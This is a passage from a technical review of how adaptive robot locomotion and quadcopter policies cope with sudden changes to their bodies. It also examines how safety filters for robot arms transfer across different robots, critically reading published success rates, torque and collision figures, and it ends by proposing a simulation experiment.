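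Robots also leave less time for a person to intervene. Adams had 17 seconds between the start of the final oscillation and the break-up, and the MH-96 stayed on. The 0.4-metre pendulum robot described earlier has 0.28 seconds before its fall becomes unavoidable, about as long as a person takes to react to a signal. Its fallback controller would have to take over automatically and work on the changed body.

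## Experiments with policies that work out their body while moving

Learned policies have recovered from locked knees, added loads and the loss of a robot's lower legs, usually within seconds. Most of the experiments measured whether the robot kept walking or flying. They give much less evidence about which limits the robot broke before it recovered.

### RMA and the half-second history

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced a design that several later systems follow. They trained a walking policy in simulation for a 12-kilogram four-legged robot. One network compressed 17 numbers about the robot's body and surroundings, including the load, the friction and the strength of each motor, into eight numbers for the policy. A second network learned to estimate those eight numbers from the last half-second of motion, because a real robot does not have the original 17.

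The estimate updates ten times a second, while the policy acts a hundred times a second. After a sudden change, the policy can run for up to 0.1 seconds before it receives an estimate that includes new data.

The simulation test was severe, because the load, friction, motor strength and other properties changed about once a second on average. RMA succeeded in 73.5% of runs. A comparison policy that received the true values of these properties succeeded in 76.2%, so it still failed in almost a quarter of runs. Having to estimate them lowered the success rate by 2.7 percentage points.

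### How LocoFormer learns

Half a second of history can be enough when training covers a single robot with moderate variations. LocoFormer, the walking policy of Liu and colleagues, must control far more bodies without a description of any of them. The researchers generated about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. They varied joint order, masses, control gains and joint limits, without copying exact parameters from commercial robots.

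LocoFormer's memory can cover the last 896 steps, or about 18 seconds at 50 steps a second. Each layer of the network has direct access to at most about the last 5 seconds and gets older information only through results stored by lower layers. The memory persists from one attempt to the next, so the policy can use information from a fall in the following attempt.

The policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a PD controller turns this into torque. The training reward penalized high torque, but nothing in the policy caps it once the robot is running.

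### The ten-robot simulation

Liu and colleagues tested LocoFormer on ten simulated models of real robots that were not in its training set, with 1,000 runs per robot on rough ground. The score is the average distance the robot moved towards a random goal, scaled from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, with no earlier data from the robot | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
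| Recurrent network trained in the same way | 0.37 |
| Transformer with a description of the robot but a short memory | 0.78 |
| Specialist trained on that robot | 0.99 |

LocoFormer scored nearly as high as the specialist policies on robots it had not been trained on. But a robot that reaches the goal scores 1 even if it stumbles, overloads a motor or stamps hard on the ground.

The average score of 0.96 probably falls short of 1 mainly because about one run in 25 failed almost completely. The paper reports a spread of ±0.19, apparently the standard deviation across runs. This is close to the largest standard deviation possible with that average, √(0.96 × 0.04) or about 0.20, which occurs when 96% of runs score 1 and the rest score 0. Small shortfalls in every run would have produced a much narrower spread.

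Five seconds of practice helped most on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints, whose score rose from 0.87 to 0.96. The robot fell in its early attempts and gradually learned to stay up. Scoring starts after the practice period, so those falls do not lower the 0.96, which is evidence of after-window performance.

LocoFormer's internal activity also took time to reflect the body. In simulations of four humanoid robots, the average activity of one layer was similar for all four during the first second but formed a distinct cluster for each robot by 5 seconds. LocoFormer can evidently start walking before its activity clearly differs between bodies, perhaps by relying on movements that suit many of them.

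### Recovery on real robots

The hardware demonstrations include changes far outside the training set.

| Change | First response | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Knee locked while a four-legged robot walks | Tips forward | Walks after 2–3 seconds |
| Lower legs cut off | Steps on the spot | Walks after 7–8 seconds |
| Stilts attached to the legs | Takes a few unstable steps | Walks steadily soon afterwards |
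| Four-legged robot started upright on its rear legs | Falls | Walks steadily on the third attempt |

The time for the cut legs is uncertain, since a caption in the same paper gives "tens of seconds".

Recovery from the locked knee took about ten times the 0.28 seconds that the earlier pendulum calculation allowed before a fall became unavoidable. The gait already in use, which the pendulum calculation leaves out, must therefore have contributed much to keeping the robot upright while the policy adapted.

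The researchers locked the knee in software by replacing its target angle with a fixed value, so the motor held the joint still and the policy's commands no longer reached it. If a gearbox jammed instead, those commands would still reach the motor and could make it push against the jam. The demonstration is evidence about balance with a stiff leg, but it gives little information about torque in a jammed joint.

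Skild AI, where LocoFormer's researchers work, explains the falls in the upright test in *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025). The company switched the policy on while a four-legged robot was standing upright, and the policy controlled it like a small humanoid. A typical humanoid has ankle motors and wide feet, but each of this robot's legs ended in a passive knob with a single point of contact. The robot fell before the policy had enough data to correct this first guess.

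A learned prior can therefore produce a dangerous first move as well as a cautious one. An upright trunk on two legs probably did resemble a humanoid among the training robots. Keeping the failed attempts in memory eventually fixed the mistake, but this requires a robot that can survive a fall and a place where its fall won't hurt anyone.

Skild AI reports that LocoFormer takes from milliseconds to minutes to adapt, depending on how severe the change is. It also reports that a specialist controller flipped the robot over after it lost its lower legs, so LocoFormer's slow recovery was still a clear improvement.

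### Why a sudden change can be too fast

Liu and colleagues acknowledge on the project's website that LocoFormer may adapt too slowly to a sudden disturbance on some difficult bodies. They attribute this partly to its training, in which each simulated robot kept the same shape and physical properties, such as centre of mass, for a whole episode.

A learner can detect a fault much sooner if it assumes that its body can change. Suppose each new sample is twice as likely under the robot's true body as under the alternative. After five seconds of normal walking, an ideal learner that assumes bodies never change has 250 samples in favour of the healthy body. If a knee then locks, the learner needs another 250 samples, or five seconds, to reach even odds. If it instead assumes a 0.1% chance of a change at every step, it needs only about ten samples, or 0.2 seconds.

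LocoFormer is not an ideal learner and has limited memory, so these times do not apply to it directly. But training does not reward the policy for discounting old data if a body never changes during an episode.

Other researchers do include such changes in training. Kumar and colleagues changed the robot's properties every 2.5 seconds on average. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) started motor faults at a random moment in each episode. Their policy receives no signal that a motor has lost power and has to infer the fault from the robot's recent motion.

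Gravina and colleagues tested their policy on flat ground with a 68-kilogram four-legged robot. The policy can adjust how often the robot steps as well as its joint angles. They argue that a heavy robot cannot rely on the quick, aggressive corrections that often keep smaller ones from falling, because it has more inertia and its motors have less spare strength. A recovery time measured on a 15-kilogram robot may therefore be a poor guide to what a much heavier one can do.

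### Estimating joint limits and load within 0.4 seconds

Li and colleagues' quadruped controller uses a network to explicitly estimate the trunk's mass and each joint's range, torque limit and neutral position from its 0.4-second history. They trained the network on 147 million simulated steps from 36 versions of one robot. A history of about one second gave the lowest error, but they chose 0.4 seconds as a compromise between accuracy and efficiency. In their examples of abrupt changes, the estimates reached the true values within 0.4 seconds.

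They tested two kinds of change on a real 15.7-kilogram Unitree Go2. One restricted the three joints of the front right leg to 30% or 10% of their normal range. The other added 2.5 or 5 kilograms of batteries to the trunk. A trial counted as a failure if the robot fell or any joint moved faster than 15 radians per second.

The paper reports results relative to the best condition, so a score of 1.0 means 80% success and 13 seconds to failure. The table converts these scores back to successes in ten trials and average seconds to failure.

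| Change | Successes without adaptation | Successes with adaptation | Time without adaptation | Time with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joints limited to 10% of range | 0 | 3 | 2 s | 4 s |
| Joints limited to 30% of range | 2 | 8 | 5 s | 13 s |
| 2.5 kg load | 3 | 7 | 6 s | 12 s |
| 5 kg load | 0 | 5 | 4 s | 10 s |

Adaptation clearly helped overall, with 23 successes in 40 trials compared with 5 in 40 without it. But ten trials per condition are too few to show whether it helped in every condition. If adaptation had no effect, a difference as large as 7 successes against 3 would still arise by chance nearly one time in five.

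The abstract describes better results than these figures show. It says the robot "maintains stable locomotion" under severe changes, including "a fully locked leg and a 5 kg payload". With the 5-kilogram load, the adaptive robot failed half of its trials. Under the tightest joint limit in the table, which still left 10% of the range, it failed seven times out of ten.

Without adaptation, the real robot failed all ten trials with the tightest joint limit, after an average of 2 seconds, and all ten with the 5-kilogram load, after an average of 4 seconds. Both averages are several times longer than the estimator's history, so there was usually enough time to identify the change before the robot failed. However, the robot was moving at only about 0.2 metres per second, and some trials may have failed much earlier than the average.

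In all these trials, the change was present from the start. Li and colleagues also restricted the joints to 30% of their range and added 5 kilograms while the robot was walking. They describe representative trials in which the robot adapted but give no success rate, so the evidence that this robot can adapt to a change during a run is limited to demonstrations.

The joint speed limit of 15 radians per second makes these trials unusually relevant to safety, because a successful trial had to respect it throughout, including during the adaptation window. With a lower leg 0.2 metres long, a knee turning at that speed moves the foot at 3 metres per second relative to the thigh, so the limit alone would not make the robot safe to touch. The results also count falls and excessive joint speeds together, so a reader cannot tell which happened more often.

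### Explicit and implicit estimates

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a policy should estimate physical quantities explicitly. In simulations by Li and colleagues, policies using either explicit estimates or a compressed version performed nearly as well as an oracle policy on changed bodies. A policy that chose actions directly from the history generally did worse. Kumar and colleagues found that policies using compressed estimates succeeded in 73.5% of runs, compared with 56.5% for those using explicit ones.

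The difference may come from what the networks had to estimate. Some of the 17 properties in the RMA experiment can have nearly the same effect on the robot's motion, so a network cannot always tell them apart from the data. A compressed estimate only has to capture their combined effect on what the policy should do. Joint range and trunk mass are easier to tell apart, because a restricted joint stops short of its target while a load affects all four legs.

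The comparison with the implicit policy is also limited, because that policy received only a short history. LocoFormer is implicit too, and the LocoFormer paper argues that a few hundred milliseconds of history contain too little information when the range of bodies is wide. The paper's recurrent network scored low, which shows that the choice of network can matter as well.

Li and colleagues used explicit estimates on the real robot because researchers can inspect them. A safety filter could use them too, but most of the filters described earlier need a guaranteed range for each unknown property, and this network gives only a single best guess. Shortly after someone adds a 5-kilogram load, the estimate might have reached only 2 kilograms. A filter that used this estimate would calculate stopping distance and balance for a robot 3 kilograms too light.

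*LLA-MPPI* (2026) describes a more limited form of explicit estimation, in which a controller chooses among five models of a four-legged robot. One model represents the healthy robot, and each of the others has a different leg's three motors disabled. The controller compares the models' prediction errors over ten recent samples and keeps its current choice when the motion is uninformative. The controller's designers face the trade-off described earlier between noise in a short history and outdated data in a long one.

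### Policies that receive a description of the body

A policy has much less to work out while moving if an operator can describe the new robot to it. *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy for robots with two, three or four legs. The policy reads each robot's URDF, a standard file that lists the robot's links, joints and masses. In hardware tests, a robot succeeded if it completed a 50-metre outdoor route without a fall, an emergency stop or help from an operator.

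| Configuration | Successes |
|---|---|
| Four legs | 20 of 20 |
| Three legs | 20 of 20 |
| Two legs | 9 of 10 |
| Three legs, in an arrangement absent from training | 7 of 10 |

In the three-legged runs, the unused leg stayed attached with its joints locked, whereas the training robots with a leg removed did not carry the weight of the missing leg. The three failures in the unfamiliar arrangement happened when a swinging foot caught on a branch or a raised edge. The two-legged robot failed once, from a severe loss of balance.

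These success rates cover whole runs, but the policy's tracking scores in simulation leave out the start of each speed command. Oh and colleagues held each command for ten seconds and excluded the first two as a transient. This is reasonable for measuring how well a robot settles to a speed, but a large first error would appear in those two seconds.

An error in the robot's description file can also affect torque. PolyMorph sets each robot's PD gain from the masses in the file, and the published gains are about 1.9 times the robot's mass in kilograms. If the file omits a 10-kilogram load on a 40-kilogram robot, the gain is 20% lower than it would be with the load included, and the legs respond more weakly while carrying the extra weight.

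In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on more robot bodies improves performance on new ones. They generated about 1,000 robots, trained on up to 817 of them, and gave the policy a description of each. Performance on unseen four-legged robots levelled off after about 100 training bodies, but performance on unseen humanoids was still improving at the largest number tested.

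The researchers then restricted the knee range of a real Go2 in 12 configurations, and the policy produced a stable limp. Ai and colleagues note that their generated robots did not vary in mass distribution, joint damping or actuator type within each class. The result is therefore better evidence about new shapes and joint ranges than about heavy loads or weak motors. Their main measure is average reward, so a higher value could reflect better tracking, fewer violations or both.

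### Quadcopters and the largest error

Flying robots allow a stricter test, because researchers can compare the whole flight with a planned path. In *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation*, Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues (2024) trained one policy for quadcopters of very different sizes. The policy issues motor commands 500 times a second and estimates the vehicle's properties from the last 0.2 seconds of flight.

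In simulation, a run counted as a success only if the quadcopter stayed within 2 metres of its path at every point. This criterion measures per-run survival, but 2 metres is a generous limit for a machine with arms at most 22 centimetres long. The policy succeeded in all 100 runs, compared with 77 for the best L1 adaptive controller and 22 for a controller that assumed an average quadcopter. No failures in 100 runs gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate for similar quadcopters is below about 3%. When the researchers made the range of bodies 16 times wider than in training, the success rate fell to 95%.

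Zhang and colleagues flew real quadcopters weighing 267 and 985 grams in a circle and reported the largest position error. They compared the adaptive policy, with three flights per test, against a conventional controller that engineers had tuned for each vehicle.

| Condition | Small, tuned | Small, adaptive | Large, tuned | Large, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.09 m | 0.10 m | 0.11 m | 0.12 m |
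| Off-centre load | 0.44 m | 0.19 m | 0.70 m | 0.25 m |
| Wind | 0.25 m | 0.19 m | 0.58 m | 0.34 m |

A designer can use these figures to set a clearance. The large quadcopter's arms reach 0.18 metres from its centre, so with the off-centre load its path would have had to stay at least 0.43 metres from a wall under the adaptive policy and 0.88 metres under the tuned controller, plus a little for the propellers. Even under the adaptive policy, the load doubled the largest error, so a clearance based on undisturbed flights would have been too small.

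The researchers also reduced one motor's thrust by 20% and had each quadcopter take off and hover. The tuned controller failed on the large vehicle, while the adaptive policy kept it in the air. That motor was already weak at take-off, so the test does not show what would happen if it weakened in mid-flight.

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) tested a much smaller policy, with 2,084 parameters, on ten real quadcopters weighing 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. In some tests they switched the policy on in mid-air, so it had to identify the vehicle before the vehicle crashed. They report that the policy adapts within milliseconds.

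A policy without memory that has to fly many vehicles must be cautious enough for the weakest, even when it controls a strong one. This caution protects weak vehicles, but Eschmann and colleagues treat it as a drawback that an adaptive policy can avoid. An adaptive policy that mistakes a weak vehicle for a strong one would fly it without that protection.

### Peak torque, contact force and early violations

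Kumar and colleagues come closest to reporting how hard a robot strained while its conditions changed. Their simulation results include average torque and a measure of how hard the feet hit the ground.

| Policy | Success | Torque | Ground impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the true properties | 76.2% | 485 | 3.90 |
| RMA | 73.5% | 500 | 4.27 |
| Explicit estimates | 56.5% | 566 | 4.03 |
| RMA without its estimator | 52.1% | 524 | 4.55 |

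The robot succeeded far more often using RMA than using the policy with explicit estimates, but its feet hit the ground slightly harder, so a higher success rate does not imply gentler contact.

Averages can also hide a brief overload. If torque rises to five times its normal level for 0.1 seconds in a ten-second run, the average increases by only 4%. Average torque differs by 3% between RMA and the fully informed policy, which could come from a small constant excess that a gearbox might tolerate, or from one such spike per run, which might break it.

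Kumar and colleagues plotted the torque in one knee of the real robot during a single walk across an oily sheet. After the robot slipped and recovered, the torque settled slightly higher than before. The plot covers the period when the policy was adapting, but it was adapting to a change in the ground rather than in the robot's body.

None of the hardware results described here include peak torque, contact force or the number of limit violations just after a body changed. The closest substitutes are Li and colleagues' joint-speed limit and Zhang and colleagues' largest position errors. The demonstrations of rapid recovery therefore support claims about balance and tracking, but they don't show whether a motor exceeded its rating or a foot struck something too hard.

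Hardware tests also tend to leave out the most destructive cases. To protect their robot, Kumar and colleagues compared only three controllers on hardware and stopped testing a controller after two trials if it failed badly. Zhang and colleagues imitated a weak motor in software to avoid crashing a quadcopter.

Some of the missing data would be easy to collect. A PD controller already uses the target angle, actual angle and joint speed at every step, and these determine the torque it commands. Researchers who logged these three signals could report the peak commanded torque from their existing data. Contact force is harder to obtain because it requires force sensors or a model of the body that is still accurate after the change.

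## Experiments with manipulation policies and safety filters on unfamiliar arms

A robot arm bolted to a bench cannot fall over, so experiments on arms mostly measure collisions. In the experiments in this section, the software also has an accurate description of the arm, so they test the mildest kind of embodiment shift. Collisions are still common because many manipulation policies control only the hand.

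### How one hand motion can be safe or unsafe

A policy that outputs hand positions can learn from many robots at once, or from people carrying a handheld gripper, because "move the hand 10 centimetres left" means the same on every arm. The elbow and the links take a different path on each one. Suppose one arm has an upper arm and a forearm of 0.35 metres each, and another has two links of 0.5 metres. Both hold the hand 0.6 metres in front of the shoulder, at shoulder height, with the elbow pointing up. For links of length L, the elbow is then

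√(L² − 0.3²)

above the shoulder, or 0.18 metres for the first arm and 0.40 metres for the second. A shelf 0.3 metres above the shoulder leaves room for the first arm but not for the second. If the hand moves back to 0.4 metres, the first arm's elbow rises to 0.29 metres and almost touches the shelf.

A single arm can also reach the same hand position with different joint angles. Six numbers specify a hand's position and orientation, so an arm with seven joints has one extra degree of freedom and can usually swing its elbow while its hand stays still. As with Dream-1, the software that converts hand positions into joint angles determines where the elbow goes.

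In *EmbodiSteer*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained policies for three simulated tasks on demonstrations by a floating gripper with no arm attached, then ran them on nine different arms. The arms completed the task in 90% of episodes without obstacles. With obstacles around the workspace, they completed it in 36% of episodes and collided in 58%. When the task was to turn on a tap, the KUKA iiwa 7 collided in 28% of episodes and the Franka Panda in 94%, with the same policy and obstacle layouts. Adding obstacles to the demonstrations for this task raised success by only 2.4 percentage points, since a floating gripper can't demonstrate how to keep an arm's elbow clear of them.

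Success rates alone can hide these collisions. On two real robots, the unmodified policy completed 25 of 60 trials with obstacles present. The robot hit something in 58 of the 60, so at least 23 of the 25 successes included a collision. The obstacles could move, so an arm could knock one aside and still finish its task.

### One learned filter for five robots

Tabbara and colleagues used CrossSafe to test whether a single learned filter could prevent such collisions on several robots, including one left out of its training. One network estimates the reachability value described earlier, which is the clearance the robot can still keep if it carries out the proposed command. If the estimate is negative, a second network replaces the command with a new movement for every arm joint, so it can move an elbow as well as a hand. The networks treat each link as a separate item with its own position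 and velocity, so they can handle arms with different numbers of joints.

The tests used five simulated two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking blocks and placing bread in a basket. An ordinary motion planner proposed the movements without accounting for a drink carton in the way. The researchers trained five filters, each on four of the robots, and tested each filter on all five, with 50 episodes per task and robot.

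| Measure | No filter | Robots used in training | Robot left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |
| Tasks completed | 32.2% | 23.7% | 29.4% |
| Average contact force | 179.6 N | 113.6 N | 102.9 N |
| Steps on which the filter took over | – | 13.2% | 9.2% |

The filter therefore transferred, but it removed fewer than a quarter of the collisions on the left-out robot. The remaining collisions may occur because the filter intervenes late. Its training discounts the future by 10% at each step, so a collision 25 steps (one second) ahead has about 7% of the weight of an immediate one.

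The average forces count episodes without a collision as zero, so they partly reflect how often collisions happen. Dividing each average by the share of episodes with a collision gives about 280 newtons per colliding episode without the filter, 285 with it on the training robots and 207 with it on the left-out robot. On the training robots, the filter therefore made collisions less frequent but did not reduce their force. Each episode's force is the median over the moments of contact, so these figures don't show the peak force.

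### Differences between the robots

The averages combine very different results. The next table gives collision rates and, in brackets, the share of tasks completed. The bracketed figures are averages of the published results for the five tasks.

| Robot | No filter | Used in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% (32.8%) | 42.5% (27.9%) | 40.0% (30.0%) |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% (24.0%) | 13.3% (2.2%) | 44.4% (4.0%) |
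| Franka Panda | 66.0% (40.4%) | 57.1% (28.0%) | 60.4% (45.2%) |
| UR5 | 61.2% (37.2%) | 56.9% (37.6%) | 48.4% (38.8%) |
| Piper | 51.6% (26.8%) | 29.3% (22.6%) | 56.0% (29.2%) |

The collision rate fell most on the Aloha-AgileX, but that robot also finished 2% of its tasks instead of 24%. On the other training robots, the average collision rate fell only from 63.5% to 46.5%.

When the Piper was left out of training, it had 11 more collisions in 250 episodes with the filter than without it, which could be chance. The UR5 had fewer collisions when it was left out than when it was in the training set, so differences of several percentage points between trained filters are probably weak evidence about a particular body. Even so, an operator who installed this filter on a new robot could not tell beforehand whether it would help.

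The Franka Panda was the hardest test of transfer, because it has seven joints per arm and the other four robots have six. A filter trained only on six-joint arms had to produce an extra joint command, but it still reduced the collision rate from 66.0% to 60.4%. Three simpler versions of the filter, which lacked some of its information about link motion or distances, raised the rate above 66%.

The left-out robots were excluded only from the filter's own training. CrossSafe builds on HoloBrain-0, a pretrained model that encodes camera images and the robot's posture, which Tabbara and colleagues kept frozen. They note that HoloBrain-0's original training data may have included the left-out robots. The results may therefore overstate performance on a truly unfamiliar robot.

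The filter is also too slow for the experiment's control rate. A full calculation took 73 milliseconds on the researchers' graphics processor, while the robot needed a new command every 40 milliseconds. A simulator can be paused during each calculation, but a real hand moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel nearly 4 centimetres. Tabbara and colleagues have not tested CrossSafe on hardware, and they state that it provides no formal guarantee.

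### Filters that use the new robot's own model

Other filters use the new robot's description file to calculate where every link will be, then check those positions against a map of the obstacles. They don't rely on anything learned about safety from past robots.

EmbodiSteer, the method of Wang and colleagues, works inside a diffusion policy, which starts from a random sequence of movements and refines it step by step. EmbodiSteer stores the sequence as joint angles for the arm in use. At each step it converts the angles into hand positions for the policy to refine, then converts the result back. Wherever the sequence would bring the arm within a set distance of an obstacle (5 to 10 centimetres, depending on the task), it adjusts the joints in the way that disturbs the hand least.

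*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter first released as Any-Body Guard. Before each small movement, the filter samples 1,024 nearby sets of joint angles and checks each for collisions in a simulated copy of the robot and its surroundings. It then removes the parts of the sampled region that contain collisions, samples again, and repeats until the remaining region passes a statistical test. If the remaining region is smaller than the set of movements the policy could command, the filter shortens the proposed movement without changing its direction.

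| Filter and robots | Collisions without the filter | Collisions with it | Task success without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbodiSteer, nine simulated arms | 57.6% of episodes | 11.5% of episodes | 35.7%, 64.2% |
| EmbodiSteer, real UR5 and Panda | 58 of 60 trials | 4 of 60 trials | 25 and 47 of 60 |
| X-Safe, simulated Panda | 31.3% of time steps | 0.04% of time steps | 73.3%, 66.4% |
| X-Safe, real xArm7 | 25 of 25 trials | 0 of 25 trials | 52%, 44% |

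These reductions are much larger than CrossSafe's, but the tasks, obstacles and units differ. Over 200 episodes of about 1,057 steps each, a rate of 0.04% is about 85 steps in collision, which could be one long contact or 85 brief ones in different episodes. The xArm7 had no collisions in 25 trials, but its true collision rate could still be as high as 11%.

In one case, EmbodiSteer did not reduce collisions at all. On the tap task, the Rizon 4 arm collided in 88% of episodes both with and without it. Wang and colleagues explain that the method approximates the arm's motion near its current posture and caps each correction, so it cannot guarantee a collision-free path. It also acts only when the arm is already close to an obstacle, which may be too late to choose a different route.

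The X-Safe filter ran with nearly the same settings on both arms, and no safety model was trained for either. Each arm had its own policy, so the experiment shows that the filter can move between bodies but doesn't test whether a policy can. The filter also made the task slower. With the obstacle present, successful runs on the xArm7 took 97 seconds with the filter and 54 without it. Success also depended on what the filter did when its statistical test failed. The Panda's success rate was 66% when the filter moved the arm towards the middle of the region that seemed free, and 44% when it stopped the arm, because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

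### Limits on a foundation model's commands

The third filter, ATACOM, enforces known limits on the commands of a robot foundation model. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, write the corrected command as

a_safe = a_drift + a_err + B(s)a,

where a is the model's command and s the robot's state. The matrix B(s) turns the command so that the robot moves along the edge of the safe region instead of across it. The first term compensates for motion that would occur without a command, and the second pushes the robot back if a disturbance has carried it over a limit. The layer can update these terms 60 times a second while the foundation model produces commands 15 times a second.

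One experiment tested a safety layer with π0, a vision-language-action model, on a real Franka arm that had to put fruit and balls into a box. Every run with the layer was safe. Without it, the arm often struck the table or knocked over obstacles. The layer lengthened successful runs from an average of 23 seconds to 25. In the easiest task, it also raised the success rate, because the arm gripped better when it did not hit the table.

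A second test used Octo, another robot foundation model, to play air hockey with a KUKA arm. Octo had learned the game from safe demonstrations, but in simulation it still broke the limits unless the layer was active. In an earlier test on the physical robot, Tölle and colleagues found that the unfiltered model's violations grew as it trained longer on the task. This is direct evidence against relying on safe demonstrations alone. However, the researchers had fine-tuned each model for the robot it controlled, so neither test involved an unfamiliar body.

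### How strong the guarantees are

EmbodiSteer offers no guarantee, and X-Safe offers one that covers a single movement at a time. With the settings used in the experiments, there is at most a 0.5% chance that more than 2% of an approved region is in collision. Beaudin and colleagues convert this into a chance of collision by assuming that the policy is equally likely to choose any point in the region. That assumption may not hold when the policy is reaching for an object close to an obstacle.

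The guarantee also weakens quickly over a run, because the 0.5% adds up with every movement and reaches 100% after 200 movements. The measured collision rate is far below 2%, so the experiments are better evidence for X-Safe than its theorem.

ATACOM has the strongest claimed guarantee. According to Tölle and colleagues, earlier theory shows that the robot stays within its limits, and that disturbances of limited size cause only limited violations. The guarantee requires a model of how commands change the robot's state and an exact, smooth formula for every limit. Such formulas are easier to write for joint ranges and table edges than for a room full of unfamiliar objects.

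X-Safe and EmbodiSteer check only geometry. Neither calculates how far a fast or heavily loaded arm will travel before it stops, and no test of the three filters reports motor torque or contact force. Even where the collision rate is low, then, these experiments don't measure most of the other constraints on a new arm.

### The case for sharing safety knowledge

Tabbara and colleagues argue that avoiding a collision is largely the same task for every robot. Each has to detect an obstacle, recognise that it should avoid it, and choose a general direction of escape. Only the joint movements depend on the body. If so, experience from one robot should make another safer.

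The best practical argument for this view is that a map of the obstacles in a cluttered home may be harder to obtain than a description of the robot. CrossSafe works from colour and depth images, although it was trained with exact distances from the simulator. The other filters need a person or another program to specify the obstacles. Wang and colleagues assumed the position and shape of every obstacle were known, and Tölle and colleagues drew the boxes around objects by hand to make their tests reliable.

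The evidence that training a filter on more bodies helps is still weak. On unfamiliar robots, filters trained on four bodies had a collision rate of 49.8%, compared with 54.4% for filters trained on one. Filters within each group differed from one another by about eight percentage points, so the benefit of more bodies could be smaller than this, or absent.

Tabbara and colleagues also built a version on a different pretrained model, X-VLA, which gave the filter only the position and orientation of each hand. On left-out robots, this version had a collision rate of 53.8% and an average contact force of 247 newtons, which was higher than with no filter. The different pretrained model may explain part of this, but the result fits the elbow example, because a filter without link positions cannot detect which part of the arm is about to hit something.

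### The case for separate limits

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, accept sharing perception and prediction across robots, but not safety limits. A door swings the same way whichever robot opens it, so a network can learn about doors from all of them. Stopping distance, size and joint limits differ between robots, and a network trained on pooled data will tend to estimate values in between. Suppose one robot brakes at 4 m/s² and another at 2 m/s². A network that estimated 3 m/s² for both would predict that each could stop from 1 m/s within 0.17 metres, but the second robot would need 0.25 metres.

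The design lets a policy and other software propose up to 16 short sequences of actions. A network shared across robots predicts how likely each is to make progress and how likely it is to cause a collision, then ranks them. A separate program for each robot, called a shield, removes every sequence that breaks a fixed rule on collision, joint range, speed, stability or stopping distance, however highly the network ranked it. If none remains, the robot stops, backs up, tries new proposals or asks for human help.

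Zhong and colleagues tested the design in 600 simulated episodes per configuration.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% |
| Policy with shield | 55% | 4% |
| Policy with learned ranking | 59% | 9% |
| Policy with both | 62% | 3% |

The shield prevented more collisions than the ranking did, and the ranking helped the robot finish more tasks, which supports combining learned ranking with fixed rules. But Zhong and colleagues have not run their planned comparison across different robots, or any trial on a real robot, so the central claim about different bodies is untested.

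The shield also failed to prevent collisions in 3% of episodes, even though every action had passed it. When the researchers picked at random among the permitted actions, the collision rate rose to 7%. The shield's model must therefore have missed some contacts even in simulation.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. CrossSafe reads each robot's geometry and joint speed limits from its description file, and Zhong and colleagues share everything except the limits. They disagree about whether a learned network may make the final decision. A separate rule is better for constraints an engineer can write down, such as a joint stop or a braking distance, because a retrained or mistaken network cannot change it. The case for shared learning is stronger where no reliable rule exists, such as in recognising fragile objects. A robot can use both if it applies the fixed rules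 last.

### When the description of the robot is wrong

Fixed rules for each robot depend on a correct description of that robot. If a mounting error, a longer gripper or a badly calibrated joint sensor makes the description wrong, all five methods would miscalculate the arm's position. For example, if a shoulder sensor is off by 2 degrees, the calculated position of a hand 0.8 metres away is off by 2.8 centimetres. EmbodiSteer's margin could cover this error, but X-Safe's real-robot test with a camera-estimated obstacle position enlarged the obstacle by only 2 millimetres.

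| Method | What a wrong description does | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| CrossSafe | Supplies wrong link positions and speeds to the network, with no bound on the effect | None |
| EmbodiSteer | Misplaces the hand as well as the clearance | Errors in the obstacles' position and size |
| X-Safe | Makes the statistical guarantee apply to the simulated arm instead of the real one | 20 real runs with an obstacle position estimated from a camera, without collisions |
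| ATACOM | Keeps the modelled arm within its limits; the correction term responds only to violations the model shows | Transfer of the air-hockey policy from simulation to a real arm |
| Shield of Zhong and colleagues | Breaks the assumption that the model errs on the side of caution | None |

No experiment tested a filter with a deliberately wrong description of its robot. Tölle and colleagues regard their real air-hockey trial as evidence of robustness to modelling errors, but they did not control or measure the size of those errors.

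Wang and colleagues' obstacle test is the most informative substitute. It added random errors to the position, size and angle of the obstacles in the coffee-making task. Collisions rose from 2.8% of episodes to 4.4% with typical errors of 5 millimetres, and to 6.8% with errors of 10 millimetres. Task success fell from 57% to 45%. Moving every obstacle 1 centimetre to the left has the same effect on clearance as placing the robot's base 1 centimetre too far to the right, so the test gives some idea of what a small mounting error would do.

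It is less informative about a wrong link length or a misread joint, because the resulting position errors grow along the arm and change with its posture. A forearm that is 3 centimetres longer than described may pass an obstacle safely in one posture and hit it in another. More samples would not help X-Safe detect the mistake, since every sample uses the same incorrect description of the arm.

X-Safe and EmbodiSteer check positions, which a wrong mass or a weak brake would not change, so neither filter would react to these faults. The shield of Zhong and colleagues does check stopping distance, but its guarantee excludes unmodelled loads. If the description omitted a heavy tool, the shield would make the same error as the earlier braking check that used an old mass.

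## A simulation test of constraints during a change of body

None of the experiments on learned policies described so far measured force, speed, joint range, balance and collision together just after a robot's body changed. A simulation could measure all five without breaking any hardware. The experiment proposed here is based on the theory and results above and has not been run.

The main test machine would be a simulated four-legged robot of about 16 kilograms with 12 motorised joints, which walks at commanded speeds among obstacles. A much simpler simulation of a cart that must brake before a wall should run beside it. The cart has only two state variables, distance and speed, so a computer can calculate its largest safe set exactly. Experimenters can then separate violations that a better controller would have avoided from those that were already inevitable when the body changed.

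### Predictions that could fail

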